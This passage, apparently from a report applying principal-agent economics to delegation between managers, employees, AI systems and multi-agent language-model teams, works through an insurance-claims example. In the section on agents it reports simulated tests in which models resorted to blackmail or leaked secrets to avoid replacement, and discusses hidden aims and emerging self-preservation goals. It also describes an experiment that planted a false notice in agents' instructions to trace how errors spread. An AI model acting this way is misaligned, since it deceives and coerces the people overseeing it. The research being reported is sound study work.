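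Suppose, for illustration, that experience alone tells the claims manager the best settlement in 60 per cent of cases. Let *B* and *b* both equal 1, α be 0.8, β be 0.5, and the adjuster's cost of effort be *e*²/2. If she keeps authority, he becomes informed 40 per cent of the time and her payoff is 0.728. If she delegates, he becomes informed 70 per cent of the time and her payoff is 0.740. If he still became informed only 40 per cent of the time, delegating would give her 0.680. But if she knew the best settlement in 80 per cent of cases, she should keep authority, because her payoff would be 0.832 rather than 0.800. Aghion and Tirole likewise expect superiors to keep authority over decisions in areas they know very well.

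Checking can improve behavior as well as discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand which actions are wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. In their own model, nobody knows the right action beforehand, and a superior who investigates more gives the employee less reason to look for it. In a claims department, for example, checking an adjuster's invoices should keep him honest, but second-guessing every settlement may stop him looking for a better one.

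Authority also affects what the employee tells the manager. Suppose the adjuster knows something that would make the manager's own investigation easier. If he holds authority, he gains by telling her, since she may find a good option when he finds none. If she holds it, helping her also makes her more likely to overrule him, and he gains by telling her only if β is greater than *e*, so an adjuster who works hard and dislikes her choices will keep quiet.

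A second reason to delegate, unrelated to effort, is that people accept a job more readily, or for less pay, if they control the things they care about. On this view, a decision should go to the employee when it matters a lot to him and little to the superior. The order in which the adjuster visits customers might qualify, except when a customer is living in a flooded house.

### Delegating or asking for advice

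Now suppose the adjuster already knows the fair payment, so effort no longer matters. The manager could let him decide, or ask for his advice and decide herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much an informed person will reveal to a decision-maker with different interests.

In the standard example, the truth is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker picks an action *a* and loses (*a* − θ)². The informed party wants the action to be θ + *b*, where *b* is his bias, not the private benefit *b* from the previous model. For the insurer, let 0 stand for a fair payment of 2,000 euros and 1 for a fair payment of 6,000. An adjuster with a bias of 0.1 always wants to pay 400 euros more than is fair.

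If the manager believed the exact figures she was given, the informed party would add 400 euros to each. The manager would expect this and deduct 400, so the informed party would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the true figure.

With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two ranges, here "below 3,200 euros" and "above 3,200 euros". The manager pays the midpoint of the reported range, either 2,600 or 4,600. When the fair payment is exactly 3,200, the adjuster would like 3,600, which is halfway between the two payments, so he is indifferent between them. When the fair payment is lower he prefers 2,600, and when it is higher he prefers 4,600, so he has no reason to lie about the range.

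Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general formulas for this case. An equilibrium with *j* ranges exists only if *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)), and the decision-maker's expected loss is then

1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

The bias must be below 1/4 for two ranges and below 1/12 for three. A bias of 0.1 therefore allows only two, and the loss from relying on advice is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. If the adjuster decides, he is always off by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the manager decides knowing nothing, she pays 4,000 euros every time, and the loss is 1/12.

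| Arrangement | Loss when *b* = 0.1 | Loss when *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Manager decides after taking his advice | 0.031 | 0.083 (the advice conveys nothing) |
| Manager decides uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Adjuster decides, up to a fixed limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Manager decides after an ideal mediator's recommendation | 0.030 | 0.070 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes that a principal should generally delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, the adjuster should decide whenever his bias is below about 0.289, or 1,155 euros. Delegation also beats advice at every bias for which advice is informative, because the insurer loses more by relying on advice it cannot fully believe than by letting the adjuster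 overpay by a known amount.

The size of the bias matters only relative to the manager's uncertainty. If she already knew that the fair payment lay between 3,500 and 4,500 euros, the same 400-euro lean would be a bias of 0.4, and she would do better to pay 4,000 without asking him.

The manager also has better options than delegating fully or not at all. Jain and Roy explain that the best fixed rule in this setting lets the adjuster choose anything up to 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.3, the limit is 4,800 euros and the loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054. The insurer's payment code could enforce such a limit, but the manager has to honour every figure below it, even when she could guess from the adjuster's choice that he was overpaying.

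A neutral mediator can hear from the adjuster and recommend a payment, which the manager may refuse. This works less well than the limit, but it still gets some information from the adjuster at 0.3, where direct advice fails.

An approval step may be worse than a limit. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A plausible reason is that an employee who expects a veto shapes his proposals to avoid it, so they reveal less of what he knows. This finding conflicts with insurers' preference for approval steps.

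The figures for advice are also optimistic, because they assume that the manager and the adjuster settle on the most informative way of communicating. There is always another equilibrium in which the adjuster says nothing useful and the manager ignores him, and neither can do better by changing behavior alone. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts avoiding this risk as a practical advantage of delegation, which has only one equilibrium in the setting it studies.

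Participants in laboratory experiments are more honest than the theory predicts, which strengthens the case for advice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, studied a choice among three projects in which only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three situations, the manager and worker both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite reversed those payoffs, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could take the worker's advice or let him choose, with or without first removing some of the projects.

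Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted. Managers often kept authority and relied on workers' messages. Those who delegated restricted the worker more as conflict became more likely, as theory predicts, but there was no significant steady relationship between the likelihood of conflict and whether managers delegated or asked for advice. The researchers suggest that even a few managers who take messages at face value can give self-interested workers a reason to send informative ones. They also describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim in which many managers declined to delegate even when they would have gained from it.

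None of this refutes Dessein. His ranking assumes a known bias, and in this experiment the conflict depended on something only the worker knew. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that advice can also win when the manager has private information of her own or the worker is only partly informed. A real claims manager probably meets both conditions. (When several people or agents must fit their decisions together, that need can favour central control for separate reasons, which the next section covers.)

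### Choosing between a person and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by putting an AI in the superior's place. The principal gives final authority to either a human agent or the AI, and the human agent then decides how hard to work. With probability *E*, which everyone knows, the AI learns what every project is worth at no extra cost. In the basic version, the AI always favours the principal's preferred project. If the human agent or the AI lacks authority, it can report its findings to the other, which can verify them.

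The payoffs are those in the first table without the superior's cost of effort, so the earlier numbers still apply. Suppose an AI finds the insurer's best settlement in 60 per cent of claims, and α and β are again 0.8 and 0.5. The insurer gets 0.740 if the adjuster decides and 0.728 if the AI does. The AI's aims match the insurer's perfectly, yet it should not decide, because the adjuster would then find the answer in 40 per cent of claims instead of 70. Once *E* reaches α, the AI should always have authority. (The working paper also gives a shortcut for this particular cost of effort, according to which the AI should decide even here. The shortcut appears to have the ratio of the two efforts upside down, since the paper's own payoffs give the opposite answer.)

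A more reliable AI can also make the principal worse off, because the human agent puts in less effort as the AI improves. If α is 0.9 and the cost of effort is unchanged, the insurer gets 0.9 with no AI and 0.836 with an AI that has authority and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The insurer gains from installing the AI only if it succeeds more than about 89 per cent of the time.

That result depends heavily on the cost of effort in the example. At this cost, an adjuster working alone finds the answer every time, so the AI has nothing to add. If the cost were 50% higher, he would succeed alone only two-thirds of the time, and the same AI would raise the insurer's payoff from 0.6 to about 0.82. The argument for a weaker AI therefore holds only if the human agent is very good when he tries and his effort falls sharply when he has help.

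Bias in the AI can help the insurer for a similar reason. Suppose the adjuster decides, his interests nearly match the insurer's (α is 0.9 and β is 1), and an unbiased AI succeeds in 40 per cent of claims. He becomes informed in 60 per cent of claims, and the insurer gets 0.70. Now suppose that half of the AI's successful searches produce a settlement worth 0.9 to the insurer and nothing to the adjuster. To avoid those settlements, he raises his own success rate from 60 to 80 per cent, and the insurer gets about 0.80.

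Athey and colleagues sort the possibilities into four types.

| Type of AI | Who decides | When it suits the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI is highly reliable and has little bias |
| Augmentation | Human agent | The AI is fairly weak, the human agent's aims are close to the principal's, and his effort hardly responds to the AI |
| Unreliable | AI | The AI could be strong and the human agent's aims are not close, but his effort responds sharply, so the principal holds the AI's reliability down |
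| Antagonistic | Human agent | The AI is fairly weak and the human agent's aims are close, but his effort responds sharply, so the principal biases the AI against his wishes |

The last two types are drastic remedies, and they look attractive partly because the paper considers only who should decide, not pay or job design. An insurer could instead pay the adjuster for accurate settlements. It would also have to consider what he might do if he found out that his employer had rigged the software against him.

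### Recruiters who relied on the AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering post and to judge them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers.

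He assigned recruiters at random to one of four conditions: a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one right about 75 per cent of the time, or no algorithm. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was. They reviewed four applications without help and then eight with the algorithm, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback. Everyone earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. After he removed 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 evaluations remained.

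On average, recruiters did better with any algorithm than with none, and those with the perfect one did best. But recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm outperformed those with the 85 per cent one, spent more time on each application and followed the recommendation less often. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker algorithm. When the algorithm was perfect, they did worse than novices because they kept overriding it.

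The strength of the result depends on the measure of accuracy. Dell'Acqua used a simple right-or-wrong score and a ten-point score that also counted the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters using the weaker algorithm scored higher on both, but the difference was statistically significant only on the ten-point score, so some of the gain may have come from better-judged confidence rather than more correct decisions.

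The experiment is better evidence for the assumption about effort than for any conclusion about authority. Recruiters made the final decision in every condition, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the algorithm decides. Such a test could easily favour the algorithm. If recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm were right less than 85 per cent of the time, the firm would have done better to let the 85 per cent algorithm decide alone. Dell'Acqua also thinks stronger incentives or more engaging work might keep people attentive without giving them a weaker AI.

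Later evidence points in a similar direction but doesn't settle the matter. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reports a study in which management consultants' performance with GPT-4 rose by 40 per cent on tasks the model could handle and fell by 19 percentage points on tasks just beyond it. In another study it cites, ChatGPT cut the time people took on writing tasks by 40 per cent, mostly by replacing their effort. Neither result isolates the effect of who had the final say. Only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's own systematic review offered direct evidence on dividing decision authority between people and AI. The review covers research on human-centred industrial work, so a wider search might find more.

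### Do these models apply between agents?

A coordinator in a multi-agent system resembles a manager with employees. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that researchers should analyse these systems with the economics of that relationship. It says the analysis fits when one party knows things the other cannot easily observe and the two parties' goals can diverge.

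There is a good case that agents know things their coordinator doesn't. Each agent works from its own instructions and documents, and the coordinator usually sees only the output. As the previous section explained, an agent's stated reasons are a poor substitute for seeing that material. A coordinator could in principle read everything its agents read, but its capacity is limited, and if it repeated all their work it would have no reason to delegate. Better monitoring would therefore probably narrow the gap in knowledge but not close it.

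The evidence on goals is more mixed. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated workplace tests in which models from all the developers studied sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They use the economic term "adverse selection" for an agent that hides its true aims until it is deployed, and "moral hazard" for one that misbehaves unseen afterwards. But most of this evidence concerns a model in conflict with people, often under deliberate pressure, and Rauba and colleagues describe one language model scheming against another as a forward-looking case.

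They hope the economic account will offer remedies for problems as well as names for them. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner slacks off. A bonus of 100 dollars for a rich find leads him to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 dollars to about 1,433.

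It isn't clear what the insurer could offer an assessor agent instead of the 100 dollars. Rewards during training are the nearest equivalent, and Rauba and colleagues say these have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging. They also leave open what a contract with a language model would be. Their other type of remedy, restricting what the agent may do, transfers much more easily, because a payment limit works whether or not the agent has preferences.

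#### The objection about effort

Aghion and Tirole's main reason to delegate is that an employee stops looking for information when someone may overrule him. This argument assumes that he finds effort burdensome. Athey and colleagues say that AIs have no significant effort costs beyond the fixed cost of developing them. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) disagree. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, they include operating and capability costs each time an organisation uses an AI.

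But the incentive argument depends on who pays for the assessor's computation, and the insurer does. The assessor loses nothing by reading forty more documents that the reviewer may ignore. If its effort really doesn't depend on who decides, the earlier arithmetic applies. A superior that can overrule the assessor then gains nothing by giving up that option, so it would be a mistake to give an agent authority just to motivate it.

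An agent could still act as if it wanted to avoid effort, for example because its training favoured short answers or because it was instructed not to duplicate the reviewer's work. The experiment on send-back rights, described later, partly addresses whether language-model workers do less when another agent can reject their output.

But the people in the pipeline still have reasons to save effort. If the insurer gives the assessor agent final authority, the adjuster has less reason to visit the kitchen, just as he would if the manager kept that authority. Aghion and Tirole's argument is therefore probably more useful for predicting how employees will respond to agents than for deciding which agent should command another.

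#### The objection about interests

The adjuster's fondness for one contractor persists from claim to claim, but an agent's leaning may change with a rewritten instruction or a new version of the model, and two copies of the same model with different instructions may lean in opposite directions. Rauba and colleagues answer a related objection, that people are not rational maximisers either, by saying that developers train and deploy agents to optimise objective functions, so the economic assumption suits agents better than it suits people. But although training towards an objective shapes how a model behaves, it doesn't follow that the finished model calculates what it stands to gain before it reports a figure.

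The distinction can reverse Dessein's recommendation. Suppose the assessor always proposes 400 euros more than the insurer would want, because its instructions stress customer satisfaction. If this bias isn't strategic, the manager can subtract 400 from every proposal and pay exactly the right amount. Her loss is then zero, compared with 0.010 if the assessor decides. Advice is now better than delegation, although the bias is as large as the adjuster's. If the assessor raises its proposals once it learns of the deduction, Crawford and Sobel's problem returns and delegation may be better again.

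### What the insurer could measure

Most of the quantities in these models correspond to something in practice, and the insurer could estimate several of them from old claims before moving any authority.

| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Bias | The manager settles a sample of old claims after reading everything the assessor read. The bias is the average gap between its figures and hers |
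| Uncertainty | How widely her figures vary among claims that looked alike before anyone opened the file |
| α | What the assessor's preferred settlements are worth to the insurer, as a share of the best available |
| *E* and *e* | How often the manager and the assessor each find the best settlement when working alone |
| Response of effort to authority | The assessor handles the same claims twice, once with instructions that its decision is final and once with instructions that the manager may overrule it. The insurer compares the documents opened and the correct findings |
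| Strategic reporting | The insurer tells the assessor that the manager will deduct 400 euros, and checks whether its proposals rise |

The last two rows matter most for agents because they test the assumptions least likely to carry over from people. These tests are also easy to run, because an agent with no memory of the first attempt can handle the same claim again under different instructions, whereas the adjuster would remember it.

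The private benefit *b* and the overlap β are harder to measure. The insurer could learn something about the adjuster's interests from what he would give up to get his way, such as a bonus or a free afternoon. An agent has nothing comparable to give up, and it may have no private benefit at all.

The manager is also an imperfect standard for what the insurer wants, because she makes mistakes and has preferences of her own. If her settlements are 400 euros too low, an unbiased assessor will look 400 euros too generous. Having a second manager settle the same sample would reveal some of these problems, but not any that both managers share. The assessor's bias can also change overnight, so a correction of 400 euros that was right in March may be wrong in April.

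## One coordinator or many deciding agents

The adjuster could settle his claim independently of other decisions, but some decisions have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the burst pipe also ruined the ceiling of the flat below, and the same insurer covers both households. If one agent finds that the leak was sudden and pays, while another blames neglected maintenance and refuses, the insurer has issued contradictory written decisions about the same leak. It could put a coordinator in charge of both agents, or leave them to agree between themselves.

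### Who plans, assigns, checks and assembles

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four ways of organising several.

| Design | Who plans and assigns the work | Who checks it | Who assembles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The designer, beforehand | Nobody | A final step that joins the outputs without comparing them |
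| Centralised | The coordinator | The coordinator, after each round | The coordinator |
| Decentralised | The agents, as they talk | The other agents, by challenging what they read | The group, by consensus |
| Hybrid | The coordinator | The coordinator, helped by direct messages between agents | The coordinator |

Suppose three agents handle the kitchen claim. One investigates the cause, one interprets the policy and one prices the floor. The policy covers laminate, but the pricing agent has priced oak.

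In the independent design, the insurer receives three reports joined together, with the oak price still in them. In the centralised design, the coordinator writes the three briefs, notices the conflict in the reports, asks for a new price and writes the settlement. In the decentralised design, the pricing agent reads the policy agent's finding and corrects itself, and the three agents exchange messages until they agree or run out of rounds. In the hybrid design, the policy agent can warn the pricing agent directly, but the coordinator still writes the settlement.

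These labels don't fully specify a design. Kim and colleagues note that a designer must also decide whether the coordinator can override an agent's finding, how it combines findings, what it remembers between rounds and when it stops. A coordinator that has to include every finding has much less authority than one that can discard them, even though the two systems would look the same on a diagram.

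### Local knowledge and the need to coordinate

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies a company with two divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in one division, and the company loses money if the divisions' decisions do not match.

For the insurer, suppose one agent acts for each household and somebody has to fix two repair dates. Each agent knows the date that suits its own household, and the contractor costs more the further apart the dates are. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the ideal dates, measured from the date everyone expected, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the dates chosen. The insurer's loss is

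(*x*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *t*₂)² + 2*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²,

where *k* is the need to coordinate. Each agent gives weight λ to its own household's losses and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = 1/2 it wants what the insurer wants, and at λ = 1 it cares only about its own household.

A coordinator that knew both ideal dates would choose

*x*₁ = ((1 + 2*k*)*t*₁ + 2*k**t*₂)/(1 + 4*k*),

which moves each household's date towards the other's. But it has to ask the agents for the dates, and an agent that favours its own household thinks the coordinator moves its date too far, so it exaggerates. The stronger the need to coordinate, the more the coordinator moves the dates and the more the agents exaggerate. With λ = 0.6, an agent would like to overstate its household's need by about 3 per cent when *k* is 0.1 and by 17 per cent when *k* is 4. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the coordinator then learns only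 a range.

If the agents decide for themselves, each can use its exact knowledge of its own household and needs a message only to learn the other's plans. They also exaggerate to each other, hoping the other will do more of the adjusting. Here, though, a stronger need to coordinate makes them exaggerate less, because an agent that badly needs the dates to match suffers if the other misjudges its plans. With λ = 0.6, the desired overstatement falls from 41 to 22 per cent as *k* rises from 0.1 to 4.

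Working through the model gives these losses, expressed as multiples of the variance of the ideal dates.

| Case | Coordinator decides | Agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weak need to coordinate (*k* = 0.1), slight favouritism (λ = 0.6) | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Weak need, complete favouritism (λ = 1) | 0.332 | 0.315 |
| Strong need (*k* = 4), slight favouritism | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Strong need, complete favouritism | 1.078 | 1.133 |

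Only the last case favours a coordinator. As long as λ is below 17/28 (about 0.61), local decisions do better however strong the need to coordinate. The margin in the third row is tiny, so the result is a weak argument for removing a coordinator that already works. But it does show that a need for decisions to match does not by itself justify a coordinator.

The result assumes that agents exaggerate to get their way, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that language-model agents do this. If they report truthfully, the coordinator learns everything they know and can decide at least as well as they can.

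### Agents that want the same thing

Agents with no reason to exaggerate can still fail to share what they know. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, gave two or three agents different information about a problem, such as the ingredients in a kitchen and the guests' tastes. The agents all received the same reward, and they talked for up to six rounds before deciding jointly. For comparison, a single agent received all the information.

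The single agent usually did better. With GPT-5.1 and no calculation tools, it scored 97 per cent of the maximum on menus described in numbers, against 96 per cent for the talking agents. When the guests' tastes came as incomplete written descriptions, the single agent scored 91 per cent and the talking agents 56 per cent. The talking agents therefore found it much harder to pool information written in ordinary prose, which makes up most of a typical insurance claim.

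A third problem, dividing tasks among a team, had exceptions. GPT-4.1-mini with tools scored 68 per cent when three agents talked and 45 per cent when one agent had all the information. Wang and colleagues think talking sometimes gives agents a chance to notice their mistakes.

This is useful evidence about the drawbacks of spreading information across agents, but it helps less in deciding where authority should sit. In the task-division problem, one agent led and had the final say even in the teams whose agents talked to each other. The single agent also received everyone's information already perfectly merged, whereas a real coordinator would have to ask for it.

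Agents that already share the relevant information may not need a coordinator or even a conversation. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studied two to six simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. Whenever several wanted the same goal, each robot's own copy of the language model decided which robot should have it, without further communication.

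Five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of conflicts. The best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99 per cent of the time, and its robots finished in 13.8 steps on average, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. Llama 3.1 8B agreed only 61 per cent of the time.

The conditions were favourable because all the robots in a trial used the same model, saw the same map and knew that the others were identical copies. An agent from the insurer and one from a contractor's software supplier could not assume any of this. A fixed rule that takes one line of code also did nearly as well. When the lowest-numbered robot always won the conflict, the Gemma 4 12B robots finished in 14.1 steps.

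### A coordinator that catches errors

Besides making decisions fit together, a coordinator can check the work. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple model of how much this helps. Suppose a claim has *n* subtasks and a different agent does each one. Each agent is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single surviving error spoils the claim. All the subtasks are right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the claim fails with probability

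1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each of *n* subtasks has a chance *p* of an error, the chance of at least one error is at most *np*, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Dividing by *p* gives an amplification factor of at most *n*. When errors are rare, the factor is close to *n*.

Now suppose a coordinator catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors. Each subtask then leaves an error in the claim with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the claim fails with probability

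1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

By the same reasoning, amplification is at most *n*(1 − *d*), where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the share of errors the coordinator catches. If the agents handling cause, policy and price are each wrong 2 per cent of the time, 5.9 per cent of claims fail without a check, and amplification is 2.94. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors cuts failures to 1.5 per cent and amplification to 0.75.

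A single agent that did all three subtasks, with the same error rate on each, would also get 5.9 per cent of claims wrong. This is three times the rate for an agent that does only one subtask because there are three subtasks to get right, not because there are three agents. The model measures the value of checking.

The model also assumes that the coordinator never spoils a claim itself. It might do so by dropping the word "probably" from a report on the cause of the leak, as in the earlier example. At these error rates, if the coordinator independently spoiled more than about 4.5 per cent of claims, the insurer would be better off without it.

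The assumption that errors are independent matters most. Agents built on the same model, or working from the same incomplete file, will often be wrong on the same claims, so their errors spoil fewer claims than independent errors would but are harder to catch. If the plumber's letter is missing from the file, all three reports will be consistent with a sudden leak, and a coordinator that looks for contradictions won't find any. For that error *d* is close to zero, even if the coordinator caught three-quarters of the errors in testing.

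### A coordinator that spreads errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model what happens when agents reuse one another's mistakes. Let *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* accepts a particular false claim in round *t*. Then

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*)*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*))[1 − ∏(1 − β*s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))].

Here *r* is the chance that an agent drops the false claim, and β is the chance that a message from an agent that accepts the claim persuades its reader. The product runs over every agent whose messages agent *i* reads. Agent *i* avoids the error only if none of those messages persuades it, so repeated exposure makes acceptance more likely.

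In centralised teams, the model fitted the observed spread best with β at 0.67 and *r* at zero. With these values, if the coordinator accepts a false claim from the start, a worker that reads only the coordinator's messages has a 67 per cent chance of accepting it after one round, 89 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions to see how it would spread. They tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

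They then varied where the error began in two centralised frameworks. When it began with the coordinator, it infected 100 per cent of the team in both. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other.

The fitted model does not explain this difference. It uses one value of β for the whole team and allows no recovery, so it predicts that the coordinator will soon accept a worker's error and spread it to everyone. The coordinators must have been much harder to persuade than the workers. This reconciles the two pictures of a coordinator, because a coordinator can filter what workers send it while they accept almost everything it sends them.

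Planting the error in an agent's instructions probably exaggerates the danger, since agents normally treat instructions as reliable. An ordinary arithmetic error may not spread as easily. Even so, the insurer should check the coordinator's briefs as well as the workers' reports, preferably before the workers start. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error in round two, it had contaminated 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 when they waited until round six. The insurer could also give each worker the original documents and let it dispute the brief, but reading everything several times would cancel much of the savings from dividing the work.

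### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested the single agent and the four team designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One older model was no longer available for the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of design, model and task set. Every design had the same prompts, tools and total budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a team could not do better just by using more tokens.

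The table gives results for four of the sets. The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

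Whether a team had a coordinator mattered less than the kind of task. The centralised and decentralised teams stayed within about five percentage points of each other on these four sets, while the gap between the centralised team and a single agent reached 28 points on both financial analysis and crafting.

The records of individual runs suggest why. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and tended to search too narrowly.

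In one crafting task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three steps. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

Banu's model includes the same overhead. If each of three steps takes 100 tokens, and each hand-over takes 25 tokens to communicate and 20 to reconstruct the missing context, one agent needs 300 tokens, while three agents with two hand-overs need 390. The extra 90 tokens are worthwhile only if the next agent has information or skills that the previous one lacks. That would favour splitting the insurer's work when a claim needs separate investigations, and keeping it together when each step depends on the last.

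Hybrid teams, which combined centralised and decentralised control, took an average of 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for centralised teams and 7 for a single agent. The error rate from misunderstandings and conflicts between agents was also higher in hybrid teams, at 12.4 per cent, than in centralised teams (1.8 per cent) or decentralised teams (3.2 per cent).

The insurer's best model may be more useful as a worker than as the coordinator. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, centralised teams did better with strong workers than with a strong coordinator, in all three model families. In the *Everyone Contributes!* chain, by contrast, a weak model in the last position made the results much worse. The difference may be that a coordinator can pass on good work without redoing it, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

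#### What happened to 17.2 and 4.4

The first version of the study reported, among its main findings, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are widely quoted. Banu, who compares them with the error model above, interprets them as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's, and warns against treating them as direct estimates of *n* or *d*.

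These figures cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent failed 53 per cent of the time on average and no team can fail seventeen times as often.

The current version, revised in 2026, keeps both numbers but describes them as "trace-level" measures, which use the text agents produce during a run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues now give a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates were 37.0 per cent for independent teams, 46.3 per cent for centralised teams and 46.6 per cent for single agents. These rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often.

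Error amplification also had no significant overall relationship with performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.66). This test is weak because the analysis uses a single amplification figure for each design across all six sets of tasks. It can hardly separate the effect of spreading errors from the effects of other differences between the designs.

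The study also became worse at predicting performance. The first version explained 51 per cent of the variation in results not used for fitting. The version with six sets of tasks explains 37 per cent. A much simpler calculation using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so knowing how the agents coordinated added very little.

Another well-known conclusion is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can do about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result, but the relationship it rests on, that adding agents helps less when the single agent is better, is only suggestive after the corrections in their stricter test. The strongest relationship that survives the test is that teams do well on tasks that single agents also do well.

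The two sets of tasks added later provide separate support for the rule, which matched 94 per cent of the 16 pairs of model and task set, although each design attempted only 20 tasks per pair. The decentralised teams' gain on workplace tasks is evidence against it. If the rule is roughly right, the case for teams should weaken as models improve, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

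### Fifteen settings between the extremes

Most systems are neither fully centralised nor fully decentralised. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1, each with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents.

At a setting of 0, the whole request goes to a centralised system, where a controller plans the work, selects agents, and reviews and combines their results. At 1, the whole request goes to a decentralised system, where the agent holding the work can do it, split it or forward it to another agent. At every setting in between, a coordinator divides the request and sends each piece to one of the two systems at random, with a probability that depends on the setting. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above it.

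Peng and colleagues ran two or three complete sweeps on each test. A setting between the extremes had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases. However, there were thirteen intermediate settings and two extremes, so chance alone would often give an intermediate setting the highest score.

A bigger problem is that moving away from either extreme shifts some authority and also makes the coordinator start dividing the request. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dividing it, but some of their settings allow a cleaner comparison. The coordinator makes small pieces at both 0.0001 and 0.5, but it sends practically all of them to the centralised system at 0.0001 and all of them to the decentralised system at 0.5. The table gives accuracy at these settings and at the two extremes, in per cent.

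| Test | Whole request, centralised | Small pieces, centralised | Small pieces, decentralised | Whole request, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 64.3 |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 55.4 |
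| SMFR, reasoning | 24.3 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 4.2 |

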